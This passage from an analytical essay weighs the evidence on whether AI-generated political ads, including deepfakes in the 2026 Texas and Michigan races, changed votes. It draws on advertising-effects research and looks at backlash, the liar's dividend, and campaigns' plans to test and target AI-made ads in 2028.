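In Michigan, the complication was that Haley Stevens, who had lost the Democratic primary to El-Sayed, withdrew her support from him on the weekend before the vote and endorsed the Republican, Mike Rogers. Kight traces the break to a dispute over an ad that Stevens called antisemitic. El-Sayed eventually disavowed the ad but said Stevens wasn't welcome at his events.

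El-Sayed won despite both this quarrel and the fake board game. The result can't show how many votes he lost because of either one, or whether he lost any because of the board game. An analyst would need to know how Michigan would have voted without the ad, which can't be observed.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of AI-generated ads by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between television markets, where people tend to be similar but see different amounts of campaign advertising. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) used this method in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. Researchers could apply it to AI-generated ads by combining the Wesleyan list with AdImpact's records from the 210 media markets.

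That would work best for an expensive television ad that ran in some markets and not others. It would be much less useful for online videos, which cross market boundaries, or for AI-generated attacks whose sponsors also aired conventional ones in the same places.

### How much ordinary ads change votes

The best-known benchmark is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020). Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on 49 real ads with about 34,000 people. They randomly assigned some participants to watch campaign ads and others to watch a car insurance commercial, then asked everyone about the candidates.

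On average, the campaign ads changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, for Democrats and Republicans, and early and late in the campaign.

The study's findings apply only partly to 2026. Nearly everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas many Texans were only getting to know Talarico. Sides and colleagues found that television advertising had much larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. The experiments also measured opinions soon after viewing, so they couldn't show how seeing an ad 20 times would affect voters or how much that effect would fade by election day.

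Still, the benchmark gives a sense of scale. The six AI-generated ads from Citizens for Sanity had about 1.4 million Facebook impressions by late June. If, generously, each impression reached a different Texas voter, 0.7 percent of those voters switched to Paxton, and they still supported him in November, the ads would have gained him about 10,000 voters in a race that Talarico won by 1.2 million votes.

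About 6 percent of all voters would have had to switch from Talarico to Paxton to change the winner in Texas, roughly nine times the average effect in the 2016 experiments. The state had also swung nearly 26 points toward the Democrats since Trump carried it in 2024. An AI-generated ad could have been several times as persuasive as an ordinary one without its effect being visible in the Texas result.

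A small effect could matter in a closer contest. *The End of an Era* says that Democrats lost the governorship of Florida "by inches", and a shift of less than a percentage point can decide a race like that. Researchers looking for an AI-generated ad that changed an outcome should start with the narrowest results rather than with the most famous deepfakes.

### Comparing AI-generated ads with conventional ones

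For a sponsor who has already decided to buy airtime, the useful comparison is between an AI-generated ad and the conventional ad it replaces. If both win the same few votes, the AI ad still has some use and may have been quicker to make.

The Utah Valley University experiment comes close to this comparison because it used real and AI-generated videos with arguments about the same housing measure. Participants found the deepfakes at least as credible as the real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This suggests that an AI-generated speaker needn't make a video less convincing, as long as viewers don't realise the speaker is AI-generated.

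But the study had 632 participants, too few to settle a question about votes. To detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points between two ads in an evenly divided electorate, a researcher would need about 80,000 viewers for each ad, assuming the usual statistical standards and no other information about the participants. Asking people how they plan to vote before they watch would reduce that number considerably, but the difference between two versions of one ad could easily be smaller than 0.7 points.

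Consultants' stories about an ad that worked or backfired can't provide this kind of precision. Neither can a handful of races.

### Did the ads backfire?

Democrats had hoped the ads would backfire. In his television reply to the attacks, Talarico says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Democratic strategists told Shuham before the vote that concerns about living costs, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage Republicans might get from synthetic video.

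Talarico's victory is consistent with that view but doesn't confirm it, and Paxton's defeat doesn't prove the ads failed, because Democrats also won where AI wasn't prominent in the campaign.

Polls about AI make a large backlash look more likely than it was. In the AAPC Foundation's October survey, about nine in ten likely voters called deepfakes that put words in an opponent's mouth "completely unacceptable", even with a disclaimer. Paxton, whose campaign had done this, still got 43 percent of the vote. If Texas voters held the same views, at most a tenth of them found the practice tolerable, so at least three quarters of Paxton's voters must have considered it completely unacceptable in principle.

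Many of them may never have seen "King James" or thought it was fair to Talarico. Others presumably disliked the ad but voted for Paxton because of immigration, abortion or their party.

People's objections also depend on what they think they are seeing. The researcher Scott Brennen told Marketplace that in the New York University experiment on disclaimers, viewers who saw Michigan's label, which called an ad "manipulated", mostly suspected ordinary video editing. They didn't assume AI was responsible unless the label mentioned it. A backlash against manipulation may therefore look like a backlash against AI, and sponsors can provoke it with or without AI.

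The clearest reported backfire of 2026 was a reaction to an ad's content, not its use of AI. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, ran an ad featuring the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. People in both parties condemned the ad, and Ramaswamy defended it before taking it off the air. According to Kight, one internal Republican poll showed Acton's lead growing by six points after the ad ran.

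A six-point change is far larger than a typical ad produces, and some of it may have been sampling error or the effect of other news. But supporters of the backlash theory would need to find a change like this after a deepfake. They could start by comparing polls from just before and just after "King James", preferably polls that asked whether people had seen the ad.

### Useless, too weak, or harmful in another way?

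Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, who studies knowledge, told Axios that an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters know it is synthetic. The Pelosi experiment supports this claim, although the damage to Pelosi's reputation had mostly faded within a week. People who think the ads were useless assume that most viewers recognised the fakes and that recognising a fake removes its effect, but O'Connor's claim and the experiment make the second assumption doubtful.

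Ads can help a campaign even if they win no votes. FiftyPlusOne speculated in June that videos like those promoting Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles were aimed less at voters than at online influencers who already liked the candidate. If influencers spread a video widely, the candidate may gain followers, donations and a national profile, though these don't necessarily win a local election.

This theory fits a free post by a candidate better than it fits the $187 million in paid placement that Deck reported. It is fairly easy to test, because federal campaigns report the dates of larger donations. A jump in contributions from other states after a deepfake appeared would support the theory, especially if the candidate's local poll numbers didn't move.

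A more plausible account of the votes is that AI-generated ads worked about as well as other ads, and Republicans faced a national swing far too large for either kind of ad to overcome. This account assumes that AI-generated attacks were not much stronger or weaker than the ads they replaced. The evidence for that assumption is indirect, but it comes from both research on ordinary ads and experiments with synthetic ones, and Republicans also lost with conventional advertising.

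Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that the liar's dividend is a bigger worry than AI duping people. Vote totals can't settle whether he is right, because Talarico could win by 12 points even if Texans became less willing to believe genuine recordings of anyone, including him.

Persily is right about 2026 only if the ads made people more sceptical of real footage and politicians can benefit from that scepticism. There was no clear case of a politician benefiting in 2026, which is mildly reassuring. To test whether the ads increased scepticism, researchers would need to show people the same authentic clips before and after a campaign full of fakes. Without the earlier measurement, they couldn't tell how much of the doubt came from the ads.

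This worry could be justified even if the ads have small effects on votes, because a deepfake that gains its sponsor very little could still cause problems for other people.

### What campaigns plan to do next

The Republican losses didn't make every ad-maker more cautious about AI. A week after the vote, Greenwood published Trent Wisecup's account of writing scripts with chatbots. Wisecup called the process labour-intensive, "achingly so", but had no intention of giving it up.

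Democrats also expect to use AI more, mostly where voters won't see it. Kelly Dietrich of the National Democratic Training Committee told Shuham that AI tools can now keep updating themselves to match a candidate's voice and reflect new data from the field. The group compared AI to a capable intern in its 2025 course, and Dietrich now compares it to "a really good deputy".

Campaigns are also paying more attention to how chatbots answer voters' questions. The CampSight tool, for instance, recommends that they publish full policy proposals on their websites so that chatbots can draw on accurate information. Jordan Haines of Run for Something said that chatbots' answers already influence both how candidates think about their positions and how they write about them. Haines compared this to the way candidates have always tried to shape press coverage.

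The ads of 2026 will also give campaigns data for the 2028 presidential primaries. Axios, quoted by Political Wire, analyzed Democratic candidates' ads in states that will vote early. South Carolina Democrats talked a lot about character, education and military service, while Nevada Democrats mentioned jobs and insurance in almost half their ads. New Hampshire Democrats focused on corruption, and New Mexico Democrats focused on immigration enforcement.

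A presidential campaign could use such records to choose a topic for each state, add its own polling and voter files, and have AI produce a separate version for each group of voters. It could then test the versions and pay to show each group the one that did best. Because production is cheap, the campaign could try 40 versions of an ad when it might once have paid for two.

The other stages are harder. Nevada candidates may have talked about insurance because it persuaded people, or because their consultants all read the same poll. Testing also requires large samples. If a campaign splits 20,000 people among 40 versions, only 500 see each one, and the margin of error on each version's vote share is more than four percentage points. The version with the highest share will often have come out ahead by chance.

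Research on earlier campaigns suggests that good testing is still worth paying for. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed tests of 617 ads from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences between ads, and common theories about what makes an ad persuasive did little to predict which would do best. Lessons from 2026 may therefore not fully apply in 2028, which gives campaigns a reason to test new ads instead of relying on those lessons.

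The case for very narrow targeting is weaker. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) used test results to decide which policy ads to show to which people. In one study, this targeting was at least 70 percent more persuasive on average than the alternatives, though mainly on one of the two issues tested. But they found no further gain from matching ads to several personal characteristics instead of one. A campaign that makes separate AI-generated ads for older and younger Democrats might therefore get most of the benefit without making one for every combination of age, job and hometown.
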